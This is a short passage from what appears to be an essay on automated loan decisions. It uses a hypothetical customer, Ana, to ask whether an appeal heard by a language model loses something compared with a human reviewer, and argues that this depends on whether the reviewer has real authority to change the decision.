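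Being heard by a person may also have value beyond correcting mistakes. A language model could read Ana's proof, ask sensible questions and reverse the refusal, which would be enough if an appeal exists only to get the right answer. But if Ana is also owed the attention of another person, who knows what it is like to need money, a bank without human reviewers cannot provide it. That loss comes from removing people altogether, so a bank can avoid it by keeping reviewers who have real authority.

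The choice of human baseline matters here too. Many loan officers must follow a score and cannot change the decision, even if they sympathize with the customer. Ana gives up a real hearing by going to the second bank only if the officer at the first bank could change the decision.
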